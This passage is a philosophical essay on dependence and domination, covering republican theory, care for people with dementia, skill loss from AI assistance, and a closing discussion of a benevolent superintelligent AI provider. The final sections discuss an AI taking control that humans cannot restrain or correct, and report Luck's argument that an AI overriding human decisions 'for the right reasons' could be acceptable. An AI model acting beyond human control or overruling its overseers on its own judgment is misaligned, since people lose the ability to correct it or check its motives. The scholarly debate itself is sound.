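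The probability view can also explain this difference. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of wanting to cut the household off in a given week. If the ten decide independently, the chance that all of them will want to in the same week is 1 in a hundred billion billion, compared with 1 in 100 for a sole supplier. Both theories therefore favour many independent suppliers over one whose goodwill is doubtful, and give reasons for laws against blacklists and cartels. They differ on the sole supplier that nobody can control but everyone has good reason to trust.

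### Harm, risk or wrong

An unchecked provider is a risk in almost every real case, because people and institutions change. Its power can also do harm even if it never refuses anyone. Ana's medicine has never been late, but if she knows that the company could cut her off, she may keep her complaints to herself, avoid its critics and plan her life around staying in its favour, which would leave her worse off.

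Neither of these points applies if the company would never stop and Ana has no idea that it could. Pettit says that a person who learns only afterwards that she was under such a power will recognise that she was badly placed at the time. Yet Ana's life went exactly as it would have under the public service. Her position harmed her only if not being under another's power is itself part of what makes a life go well, even when it affects nothing else in that life. Lovett and Pettit note that republicans usually connect the value of non-domination with well-being, but that others, such as Rainer Forst, defend it on Kantian grounds. On a view like Forst's, Ana could have a complaint about her relation to others even if her life is no worse.

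Kolodny thinks the real complaint in such cases is about inferiority. As Pettit summarizes his position, one person's greater power makes another their inferior only if the stronger person uses or welcomes that power, or the weaker person submits to it, for instance by feeling afraid or grateful. Pettit objects that this requires too little of Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald is entirely well disposed to his wife Nora and regrets the power the law gives him over her, the inferiority disappears even though the law stays the same. Kolodny also holds that only human beings can be one another's superiors, so he would look for Ana's superior among the people who run the company, not in the company itself.

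If there is a wrong here, the provider may not have committed it. Pettit says that a complaint about domination may have no offender, and that its right target may be a state that could have changed the rules but did not. Ana's company did not cause her illness and may never have asked to be her only supplier.

The argument from permission does not show that this last, unnoticed kind of unused power makes a life go worse, so republicans should claim only that it is a wrong. Their critics, in turn, are committed to saying that a person can be almost entirely free while everything she needs depends on one stranger's character. The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because a company that would never stop supplying Ana's medicine gives up little by accepting a legal duty to supply it. If the company refuses that duty, she has some reason to doubt that it would never stop.

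## Can someone who cannot hold a carer to account still be free of domination?

If a public service stops Ana's medicine, she can appeal, because she knows what happened and can explain it to a court. A baby cannot appeal or leave, and neither can a woman with advanced dementia who has forgotten by lunchtime who washed her that morning. If people are dominated whenever they do not themselves control the power others have over them, then both good and bad parents dominate their babies.

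Most people believe that a well-loved baby is doing fine, even though the baby cannot hold its carer to account. This is a problem for the view that dependence is acceptable only when recipients can hold the provider to account themselves. If most people are right about the baby, someone other than the recipient can do it.

A republican who replied that domination concerns choices, and that newborn babies hardly make any, would have no republican grounds for objecting to a nursery with unchecked power over them. The reply also fails for dementia, because a woman who doesn't know what year it is may still refuse a bath or head for the garden, and the staff can stop her.

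### The people Pettit leaves out

Pettit limits his theory of justice to citizens who are "adult and able-minded" and treats all others as a special problem. Jørgensen (2018), in *Care and its Constraints*, objects that this leaves out the stages of life when people need the most care and distorts what Pettit says about everyone else. Pettit calls non-domination a "gateway good" because a state that secures it must also provide other goods, such as medical care and support for disabled people. Jørgensen asks whether securing non-domination would also secure ordinary kindness.

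He thinks it would not, because of further conditions that Pettit presents as matters of method. The state should protect choices that everyone can exercise at the same time and without another person's voluntary cooperation. Its help should not make anyone dependent on a particular person or agency. These conditions suit freedom of speech, but not the care of a frail man who needs somebody he knows to feed him. Jørgensen answers that people need intensive care at different times of life, so a society doesn't have to provide it to everyone at once. Society can also train and pay people to provide this care, without relying on friends.

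Jørgensen's main example is a woman, alone and afraid of dying, who rang the municipal care office to ask for someone to hold her hand. The office refused because hand-holding was not a registered service, and she died that night. She could speak for herself, so her case is not about people who cannot complain. If the office was only applying its list of registered services, it had little discretion, and it is hard to say that it dominated her by refusing. Jørgensen adds that anyone who worried only about domination would prefer care robots to human carers, because robots are less likely to dominate.

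The philosopher Victoria Costa defends Pettit's account of domination between individuals against some feminist objections, but she argues that his account of domination by the state needs amending if it is to protect women and other groups fully. Both parts of her argument matter in care homes. A nurse who can mistreat a patient with impunity clearly dominates that patient. The usual remedy is for the state to send inspectors, and Pettit relies on citizens to keep the state in check. People with advanced dementia can't help do that, so they need other voters to care whether the inspectors come.

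Lida Maxwell's chapter *Democratic dependency* (2019) criticises the republican ideal when it takes the form of independence. As Rousselière and Elazar explain in *Republicanizing Democracy, Democratizing the Republic*, Maxwell argues that isolation can sustain domination too, by stopping people from contesting the terms on which they live. She wants republicans to multiply the people and places we depend on, instead of asking us to stop depending. Pettit's preference for the word "independency" answers the complaint about self-sufficiency, but not the one about isolation. Maxwell is writing about political action, but her point applies at least as well to an old man whose only carer is also his only visitor, because nobody else will know if she mistreats him.

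### Letting someone else do the checking

O'Shea, in *Civic Republican Disability Justice*, tries to bring the people Pettit leaves out into republican theory. He rejects Lovett's proposal that a just society should minimise the total amount of domination. If people with severe cognitive disabilities are the hardest to protect, following that rule could mean abandoning them to make everyone else slightly safer. O'Shea prefers equal citizenship, an idea he develops from Elizabeth Anderson. On this view, society should enable everyone to function as a human being, as a contributor to shared production and as a citizen. He accepts that some people may never achieve all of this, even with someone to vote on their behalf, but he thinks it is unjust not to bring them as close as possible.

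This gives a woman with dementia a claim on her society, but somebody still has to check her nurse. Marilyn Friedman, a critic of Pettit, points out that anyone who can clean a wound can also infect it. She thinks only a totalitarian state could suppress arbitrary power wherever people depend on one another. O'Shea replies that nobody has to make abuse impossible in advance. If review and redress reliably follow abuse, the carer's power may no longer be arbitrary enough to worry about. He also argues that good care can protect a person from worse domination elsewhere, which may outweigh a little domination by the carer.

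His reply works better for wounds than for much of what happens in a care home, because a doctor can see an infection, but a carer who hurries a frightened woman through a bath leaves no mark. By the afternoon, the woman may still be upset without remembering why.

Someone also has to ask for the review, and O'Shea is uneasy about people acting for others. Two other republicans, David Casassas and Jurgen De Wispelaere, want disabled people to be able to challenge decisions about their support, with legally enforceable results. O'Shea objects that people who bring complaints to a board of professionals are still supplicants, and that they get no practice in politics if the board then acts for them. He recommends that disabled people run their own media and educate themselves politically, and that everyone receive an unconditional basic income, which would make it easier to leave a bad relationship.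 These proposals could help many disabled people. But a woman who can no longer follow a sentence cannot take part in media work or political education, and money will not get her out of a bad home unless somebody else arranges the move, so she needs someone who is allowed to act for her.

Republicans who think the person at risk must have some control herself would say that every home dominates a woman who cannot hold it to account, however well others supervise it. Those who accept control by people on her side can count a guardian as protection, but the guardian then has power over her too. O'Shea notes that mental health and capacity laws can let the state impose decisions about treatment, residence, money and even sexual relationships. If every guardian needed a supervisor, and every supervisor another, the chain would never end. But the guardian and the home can check each other if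 the guardian can challenge the home, the home can report the guardian, and neither has much to lose by doing so.

People who know that dementia is coming can also set some terms themselves, like the man who told his friend when to return the key to his drinks cabinet. They can choose a guardian and write down what they want. This is real control, which no baby has, but it covers only what they foresaw. Suppose a vegetarian writes at seventy that she must never be given meat, and at eighty-six she happily reaches for sausages. Her guardian has to decide which of her wishes to follow.

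The philosopher Anca Gheaus proposes that children have several independent carers. Jørgensen reports her argument that parents otherwise have a risky monopoly on care, which universal, compulsory and state-regulated childcare would weaken. If the parents fail, the child can turn to someone else. A baby can't seek help, but a nursery worker changing its nappy could notice bruises. Compulsory attendance is useful because parents could otherwise hide abuse by withdrawing the child.

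The same solution is harder to apply to people with dementia, because unfamiliar carers can frighten someone who cannot remember being introduced. She may be better off with two or three people who wash and dress her and a larger number who visit. The visitors need to see her often enough to notice a change and have someone to report it to, but they don't need to know how to lift her.

### Working out what a person wants

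A guardian can stand up for someone's wishes only if he has some idea what they are. *When Care and Violence Converge* (2013), which Stacy Simplican wrote as Stacy Clifford, uses Butler's idea that the self is opaque to question how well anybody can know what another person needs. In later work on carers whose autistic children hurt them, Simplican objects that Kittay overestimates what carers can do and treats the people they care for as always vulnerable.

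Simplican recommends person-centred planning, which disability activists pioneered. A wider network, such as relatives, friends and paid carers, works out what a person needs and what their community should change, and nobody's interpretation is final. A sister may know that her brother has always hated loud rooms, while a driver may have noticed that he is calm on the bus. Its members can also see when his mother needs a night off or protection from him, which she may be ashamed to ask for.

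But people can also agree on a mistake, as the parents and school staff did about the young man Jenny Morris met. He needed someone who met him elsewhere and expected him to communicate, and another teacher from the same school would probably not have helped. A network also cannot make a care home follow the network's plan, and many old people have outlived the friends who would have joined one.

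In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) considers what would enable an institution to provide good care. She identifies the background conditions that make good family care possible and applies them to institutions, rather than using the family or the market as the model, as some scholars do. She looks at the purpose of the care, who has power over whom, and whether the institution allows for differences between people and tailors care to each of them.

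In her earlier book *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto divides care into four phases, each with its own standard. Someone must be attentive enough to notice a need, take responsibility for it and meet it competently. The last phase is receiving the care, and its standard is responsiveness, which means watching how the person reacts and taking that reaction seriously. A carer might do every task on the chart competently and still ignore how the person reacts. Responsiveness matters most for people who cannot complain in words, because a responsive carer treats pushing a spoon away as an answer.

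### Edith's care home

Suppose Edith is eighty-six, has advanced dementia and lives in a care home. Her son is her legal guardian and pays the fees from her savings. Her daughter visits on Sundays. An inspector comes once a year, and a court can overrule both the home and the guardian.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can check it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shower at seven in the morning | A care assistant, following the manager's rota | The manager, the daughter | Only the assistant sees that Edith is frightened |
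| A sedative every evening | A doctor, at the staff's request | The son, a pharmacist | They hear only the staff's account of her evenings |
| Locking the garden door | The manager | The son, the inspector, the court | "Safety" sounds convincing to someone who has never seen her in a garden |
| Moving to a cheaper home | The son | The daughter, the manager, the court | The son may inherit what he saves, and the manager would lose the fees |
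| Sitting with her when she is afraid at night | Whoever is on shift | Perhaps nobody | No rule requires it |

The court can deal with the lock and the move because they last long enough for a judge to hear about them. It can't help with the shower, which is over in ten minutes. Most of Edith's life consists of brief events like the shower, and outsiders see very little of it.

Edith's son can check the use of the sedative by demanding an explanation and refusing consent. But if the nearest other home with a free room is forty miles away, he needs this one almost as much as she does. He may say nothing for fear that the staff will be short with her, or that the manager will ask him to take her elsewhere. A legal right to object is less useful to a guardian who fears the consequences of using it.

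Adding more checkers helps only if they get their information from separate sources. Suppose the son, the pharmacist and the inspector each have an independent 50% chance of noticing that Edith is getting too much of the drug. All three would miss it one time in eight. But if they all rely on the night staff's notes, and the notes don't show the problem half the time, all three will miss it at least half the time. The daughter would be a better safeguard if she sometimes came on a Tuesday evening and saw for herself whether her mother was awake.

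These people would look for different problems if they used Tronto's questions. The question about purpose is whether Edith is sedated because she is distressed or because the home is short of staff at night. An assistant who thinks the reason is the shortage may keep quiet if the manager controls her shifts, which is a problem of power. If every resident is in bed by half past seven, the home is not tailoring care to individual residents.

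Each check also has a drawback. O'Shea imagines an oversight system that slightly reduces support workers' chances to impose decisions, but requires so much reporting that they become much worse at helping. If Edith's assistant spends the last hour of her shift on forms, she cannot sit with Edith then.

### Care without checks, and checks without care

Suppose the assistant notices that Edith screams when water hits her face in the shower. The assistant tries a warm flannel in the evening instead, and Edith hums. Edith has changed a decision about her own life without making a complaint. Tronto would call this responsiveness, but it is not yet accountability, because next week's assistant can go back to the shower and nobody will ask her why.

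It becomes something closer to accountability if the first assistant writes down what happened, the daughter confirms that her mother always bathed at night, and the manager has to justify any return to the old routine. Edith's reaction then limits what other people may do to her, even after she has forgotten it. She still needs somebody to enforce that limit, although it came partly from her.

Care ethicists can explain why the assistant should pay attention to the scream, but they have less to say about an assistant who hears it and carries on. Kittay's distinction between unequal power and domination doesn't protect Edith unless someone other than the carer can apply it. Tronto comes closer to addressing this problem by asking who has power in an institution, but Edith also needs people outside the home who can make the home change.

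Republicans can supply those people, but their theory gives them little guidance on what to look for. A guardian, an inspector and a judge could all agree that the home followed its rules about showers, and Edith would still be terrified every morning. They also wouldn't learn from the theory that someone should have gone to hold the dying woman's hand.

Edith can be free of domination without holding anyone to account herself, if republicans accept that people who take her side can control the home on her behalf. She needs people who see her often, understand her reactions and can overrule the home without putting her place there at risk. If they stop coming, the home's power over her will be unchecked again, even if the staff are as gentle as before.

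## What harm remains when the provider is accountable?

Suppose the public service that supplies Ana's medicine meets every republican demand. Its officials give reasons for their decisions, and a court reverses those decisions when the reasons are bad. Ana is then not dominated, but her dependence could still harm her. The supply could fail without anyone wanting it to. She might also lose abilities she would need if she ever had to manage without the service, and she might find that nobody needs anything from her.

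### Failure without ill will

On 20 October 2025, Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and many other businesses had trouble at the same time because they relied on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power. According to Amazon's account, two automatic programs were updating the list of network addresses for a database in Northern Virginia. One was running late and wrote an old list over the current one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses, so other software could not find the database. Engineers restored the list by hand within about three hours, but the knock-on faults lasted most of the day.

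Nobody had decided to cut anyone off, and Amazon had every reason to prevent the fault. It apologised and explained what had happened, as an accountable provider should, but this did little to help people whose payments had failed that day.

People who supply themselves also suffer failures, and often more of them. Suppose each of the 100 houses in a village has its own well, which runs dry one day in 100, independently of the others. If a single pipe served every house instead and also failed one day in 100, each household would still go without water three or four days a year. But with the wells, only about one house is dry on a typical day, and its neighbours can share their water. When the pipe fails, all 100 houses are dry at once and nobody has water to share.

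The extra harm comes from connecting every house to one pipe, not from needing a water company. If the pipe failed on only one day in 1,000, most households would probably be better off with it, even without their neighbours' buckets. If nine failures in ten ended within a day, a tank holding a day's water would prevent nine dry spells in ten. Similarly, Ana would be safe from nearly every failure in her medicine supply if she kept two months' worth at home.

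Nobody chose the fault at Amazon, but Amazon and the businesses that rented from it did choose how many backups to have. Backups cost money, so those choices may have been reasonable. Before anything breaks, a court or regulator can ask an accountable provider to justify such choices. A household that turns down the tank because of its price has accepted a small risk, much as the owner of a well does. Most of this harm therefore comes from missing backups and relying on one system for too much, and the rest is bad luck, which self-sufficient people also have.

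When a well runs dry, its owner can at least dig deeper if she knows how, but people who have relied on piped water all their lives may not have that skill.

### Doctors who work with software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

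Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did both sets. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

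Other explanations are harder to exclude. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but busier doctors may also have been more hurried. The fall was largest in the two centres that started with the highest rates, and those rates might partly have drifted back towards normal anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds the season as a possible cause. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, although they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference.

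A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same loss. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without similar software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the table is better for comparing changes within each row than for comparing the two countries.

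| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seemed to have improved after the software was removed, but this gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Among the experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps at the end than at the start and three found more. The experienced doctors' overall result is compatible with no loss, but its margin of error also allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

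Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. That difference cannot be the whole explanation, because *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors who worked both with and without the software over three years. Their unassisted detection did not decline in 2,356 examinations, and those already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study was done at a single centre, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, notes that developers of the software were on the research team.

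The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill in this way is therefore weak. Even the fall seen in Poland might not be a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to help become less focused without it. Such doctors would still have the skill. Their patients would be no better off, but the doctors could recover much faster than if they had to relearn it.

### Programmers who ask for the answer

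Beginners may never learn the skills that an experienced doctor could forget. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, worked with an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The assisted group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where the research was done, gives the average scores as 50% and 67%, although 4.15 points out of 27 is a gap of about 15 percentage points. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. The unassisted programmers had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

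Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two others, who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions.

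A larger trial, reported in *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), compared two forms of AI help among nearly 1,000 students. Bastani and colleagues gave some of the students unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 for practice. Those students did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced the harm. The students who used this version also relied on AI while they practised, so reliance alone cannot explain the whole loss.

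Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that AI assistance hurt people's later unassisted performance after only about a quarter of an hour. In their second experiment, people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. The assisted group solved 71% of the last three problems, and the unassisted group solved 77%. The gap in the first experiment was much larger (57% against 74%), but the rule for excluding weak participants may have removed more of them from the unassisted group. In the second experiment's assisted group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

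The evidence is mixed. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practised with a code generator did about as well without it as beginners who had never had one. They did slightly better a week later, but that difference could be due to chance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those on the rosters of major international contests. This is a correlation, and the stronger programmers may have used AI differently.

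On balance, the experiments give good reason to think people learn less when a system does the exercise for them. They provide little evidence of how long the gap lasts, because most tested people within an hour or so. Someone who scored badly on Trio after one session might catch up in a week of using it at work.

### When a lost skill matters

A defender of dependence can accept all this and deny that it is a harm. Smith's day-labourer could not have made the shears that cut the wool for his coat, and he was better dressed because he left such work to others. Few people regret being unable to make their own medicine. Anyone who tried to learn would have little time for anything else, and the medicine would probably be worse. Kittay similarly writes that human needs are complex enough to require a division of labour, which creates dependence. People have always lost skills through specialisation,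 but what they gained was usually worth far more.

This is right about most skills. If Ana neither enjoys chemistry nor will ever need it, her ignorance of it does her no harm. But losing a skill matters if people need it when the help stops. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 30% of patients unaided. Software raises this to 36% when it is running, but relying on it lowers the doctor's unaided rate to 24%. If the software runs for a share s of patients, the doctor finds adenomas in 36s + 24(1 − s) per cent of them. This equals 30 when s is one half, so patients do better overall if the software runs for more than half of them. In the raw Polish figures, even the assisted rate was below the old unassisted one, so even running the software for every patient would not have been enough, though the difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

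Skills also matter for judging a provider. Ana cannot tell whether her tablets contain the right drug, but a chemist who works for the regulator can. In Smith's economy, other workers have the skills that one worker lacks, so a weaver who cannot dye cloth can ask a second dyer about the first one's work. It would be much worse if everyone outside the service lost the skill. The court could still demand reasons for a change in Ana's dose, but nobody could tell it whether those reasons were good, so the service would be far less accountable even though the law had not changed.

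Shen and Tamkin have a similar worry about software. People who check AI-written code need to notice when it is wrong and work out why, and the programmers in their study who had AI assistance fell furthest behind the others on questions testing this. This is a reason for some people, though not everyone, to keep the skill. A country might need a few hundred chemists who can test medicines without the service's help. They would have to keep practising, since a qualification from twenty years ago would be little help with a new drug.

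Unless another provider is ready, people who leave a provider also need the skill to supply themselves. If they have lost that skill, they must recover it before they run out of what they need. Most households could learn to bake bread again in a week and eat potatoes in the meantime. But if new chemists took five years to train and Ana had two months of tablets, her right to leave the service would be useless to her. Better pay for trainees now might protect her more than another right of appeal.

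A person may also value a skill for its own sake. A woman who loved cooking but has let a canteen feed her for ten years may regret that she can no longer make her mother's soup, even though she has never missed a meal. The canteen's rules don't prevent her from cooking again, and if she would rather spend her evenings on something else, it is hard to say that the canteen harmed her.

None of these losses comes simply from needing another person. Ana's neighbour could buy an automatic greenhouse, depend on nobody, and still forget how to look after her own plant. People lose skills when they stop practising, whoever owns the machine. The harm grows with reliance, since nobody else keeps practising when one provider does everything. The trial with hints suggests that the harm also depends on how the help works.

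Accountability may not prevent the loss, however, because people may ask for the service that causes it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 students build a small web game, some with an AI agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets. The agent's users built a better game but understood their own code less, and many liked the agent's speed and ease even though they reported understanding less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people asked for more help when it cost them less. A provider accountable to these people might well give them quick and easy help.

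### The good of being needed

Suppose Ana's sister has made the medicine for years, and the public service now takes over. Ana gets the same dose, and her sister gets her evenings back but may miss being the person Ana relied on. The sister has no grounds for appeal, because the service has done nothing wrong.

Philosophers have argued that losses like hers are real even when nobody loses income. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog identify four goods that people find in work: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. People can find these elsewhere, but paid work takes up so much of most people's time that it is the main place to find them.

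A generous provider could replace the wage and give people that time back. Someone with free afternoons can become an excellent pianist, sing in a choir and win the other singers' admiration. Contributing is harder to replace, because it requires somebody to have a use for what one does. A woman may enjoy knitting jumpers, but she contributes little if the people she knits for already own plenty.

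Kittay distrusts arguments that base support for disabled people on productivity. She warns that expecting work from people who could not work whatever adjustments were made leaves them with "meaningless tasks" instead of something more fulfilling, and that the same expectation punishes people as they grow old. In her view, a person's value comes from the chain of dependent relations that makes everyone's life possible, and someone who produces nothing belongs to that chain as much as anyone else.

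This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people who contribute nothing are worth less, but it doesn't show that they miss nothing by being unable to contribute. A man without friends is worth as much as anyone else, yet he lacks something that is good for people. Kittay herself accepts that most people want meaningful work. Ana's sister can therefore have lost something that was good for her without becoming less valuable.

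It would be odd to blame her loss on dependence, though, because it comes from Ana no longer relying on her, not from her own reliance on the service. If it is good to be needed, nobody would have that good in a world where everyone was self-sufficient. Dependence might harm people when it runs in only one direction, so that they receive everything and nobody needs them.

The help a person gives need not equal the help they receive, or go to the people who helped them. A patient who needs a nurse for every meal may be the only person who can teach his grandson chess. A contribution doesn't have to be indispensable either. A bus driver gets people to work, even though the company could replace her if she resigned. Her work would stop being a contribution only if it made no difference, for instance because the bus could drive itself just as well at no extra cost. If the company then kept her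 at the wheel out of kindness, she would have one of Kittay's meaningless tasks, and would probably mind if she found out.

Being needed can also be a burden. A daughter who gets up four times a night for her father may long for someone to take over, and Kittay's case for supporting carers starts from what they give up. Helpers who wish to be needed can even make their help worse by encouraging the "learned dependency" that Baltes described. A service that relieves the daughter at night could leave her enough energy to enjoy her father's company during the day.

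Some needs are for a particular person. If a boy wants his grandmother at his school concert, no provider can take her place, however good its services are. Other contributions are easier for a provider to replace. Accountability can help a little with these, because people can tell the provider to leave some of the work to them. Volunteers who bring dinner to care home residents are doing something the residents want, provided the residents would rather have them than machines. Residents who would prefer the machines, and ask for volunteers only to give them something to do, are just humouring the volunteers.

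## Would dependence on a benevolent AI provider be harmful?

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined computers taking control of the world and said that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Luck reports that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later welcomed the idea because a family pet always has someone to take care of it. Suppose Ana's provider is such an AI. It is far cleverer than any human, wishes her well, and makes her medicine and everything else she uses.

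Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people in this position would be slaves however well the AI treated them. He is answering researchers who work on the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to make sure that a superintelligent AI would go on caring about human interests. Sparrow doesn't claim to know whether such an AI is coming. He argues that even if researchers solved the problem, people would still be unfree by Pettit's definition of domination. His reasoning is roughly this:

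1. A superintelligent AI could interfere in almost any human choice.
2. People could not stop it, because it would outwit their attempts to limit its power.
3. Its kindness would not limit its power either, since nothing outside the AI would keep it kind.
4. Its power over people would therefore be arbitrary.
5. So it would dominate them, even if it never used that power against them.

The second step in Sparrow's argument, that nobody could restrain the AI by force, comes from the people he is criticising. They worry about an AI's motives because they believe this, and the motives would matter much less if somebody could restrain it. Anyone who rejects this step can answer Sparrow, but has less reason to work on the Friendly AI problem.

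### An AI that asks first

Sparrow considers an AI that finds out what people want before it does anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed something like this, in which people decide on the goals and the AI works out how to reach them. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that a government must justify what it does in terms its citizens accept, and that they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. The AI would meet the first condition, but people would have no way to stop it. It would be like a king who holds a referendum every week and has always respected the result, but could ignore the next one.

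An AI might also have a character that will never change. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks such an AI would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He would accept only an AI that could not act against human interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build one, or that it would count as a genuine agent. He also fears that making its motives permanent would make any mistakes in them permanent too.

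The doubt about agency matters little, because Ana needs medicine whether or not the AI is an agent. A machine with no will of its own might even be closer to the things that Rousseau thought we could depend on without losing our freedom. The worry about mistakes is more serious. If the designers told the AI to protect people's health at all costs, it might refuse Ana a glass of wine on her ninetieth birthday, and nobody could change its mind. A better limit would make the AI unable to resist correction, but people would then have a check on it, so it would no longer be the all-powerful provider Sparrow describes.

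Sparrow also expects people to pander to the AI, as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. This would harm them, since they would spend their lives guessing what the AI might dislike. But a benevolent AI wouldn't punish anyone for being rude, so people would need to pander only if they doubted its benevolence. They probably would doubt it, because they couldn't look inside the AI or protect themselves if they were wrong to trust it.

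He concedes that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, such as when they would otherwise die of a plague that only the AI could cure. So he treats the loss of freedom as very bad, but not as something people should always refuse.

### Should we want God not to exist?

Luck compares building a superintelligence, if Sparrow is right, to boarding a flight whose best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives after a few terrible days. People board ordinary flights, although some crash, because the best and most likely outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were the hijacking, nobody should board, whatever the odds of a crash.

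Luck tests Sparrow's reasoning by setting it out in three premises: we should want to be free; if so, we should not want anything to dominate us; and if so, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. He then replaces the superintelligence with the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in our choices whenever it seemed right, and we could not stop it. God might consult us, but we could never overthrow God or meet God as equals. By Sparrow's reasoning, we should want God not to exist, even if God is perfectly good.

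A republican could accept this. Luck mainly addresses people who would be glad if a good God existed, whether or not they believe in one, and these people have to reject one of the premises. The analogy is also weak because Swinburne's God cannot want to do wrong, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on its engineers. Sparrow said that an AI that could not want to act against our interests might leave us free, so perhaps he could say the same of God. But a perfectly good God might still act against our interests when that was right, and Luck bases his own proposal on this possibility.

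### Luck's "optimal freedom"

Luck imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people invent technologies that make them decadent and fearful, despite its efforts to prevent this. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or soon will. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life elsewhere. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

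He therefore rejects the premise that we should want to be free without qualification. He proposes instead that we should want freedom, but not so much that nothing could ever dominate us "for the right reasons". Being optimally free means having as much freedom as possible under a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to do so. The dominator would count the loss of freedom as a reason against interfering. Luck thinks it should not step in when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly, but should stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

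His conclusion is more modest than the story suggests. He says that creating a friendly superintelligence may be very bad, and he is not confident that one would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. He claims only that if it were the right kind of agent and creating it were still bad, our loss of freedom would not be the reason.

The story is a good argument that domination is sometimes better than the alternative. A republican would prefer a law that people control, but in Luck's story the people who control the law all want the attack. Still, the AI's power benefits the aliens, and Luck accepts that stopping the attack goes against humanity's interests at that time. So the story doesn't show that domination is good for the people dominated, or even harmless to them. If Ana doesn't plan to attack anybody, she gets little from the AI's power over her beyond protection from people who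 do.

People would also find it hard to tell whether they had the right kind of dominator. Luck's dominator is acceptable because of its motives, the thing its subjects are least able to check. An AI that interfered only for good reasons might look the same to them as one that was merely good at inventing such reasons.

### When the provider is too clever to question

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, traces the problem to the difference in ability between the AI and everyone else. When an ordinary institution dominates people, republican theorists recommend reforming it, for instance by narrowing its powers or replacing its officials. Rost argues that this will not work if the AI's superior ability is the source of domination. The law might give a parliament the right to overrule the AI, but that right offers little protection if the parliament cannot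 tell when to use it or cannot make the AI comply.

Existing institutions can be weak in one respect and strong in another. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but its governor still has to answer to legislators who can replace him. Rost expects these safeguards to fail together under a superintelligence, because they all require somebody who can judge its work independently. Better tools for inspecting AI systems could help if its reasoning were only hidden, but they would help much less if people could read every step and still not understand it.

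Ana can judge her daily medicine without understanding the AI, because she can see that the medicine works. But people couldn't judge everything a provider might do this way. If the AI rationed everyone's travel and said that this had prevented an epidemic, they would need to know what would have happened without the rationing, and perhaps only the AI could work that out.

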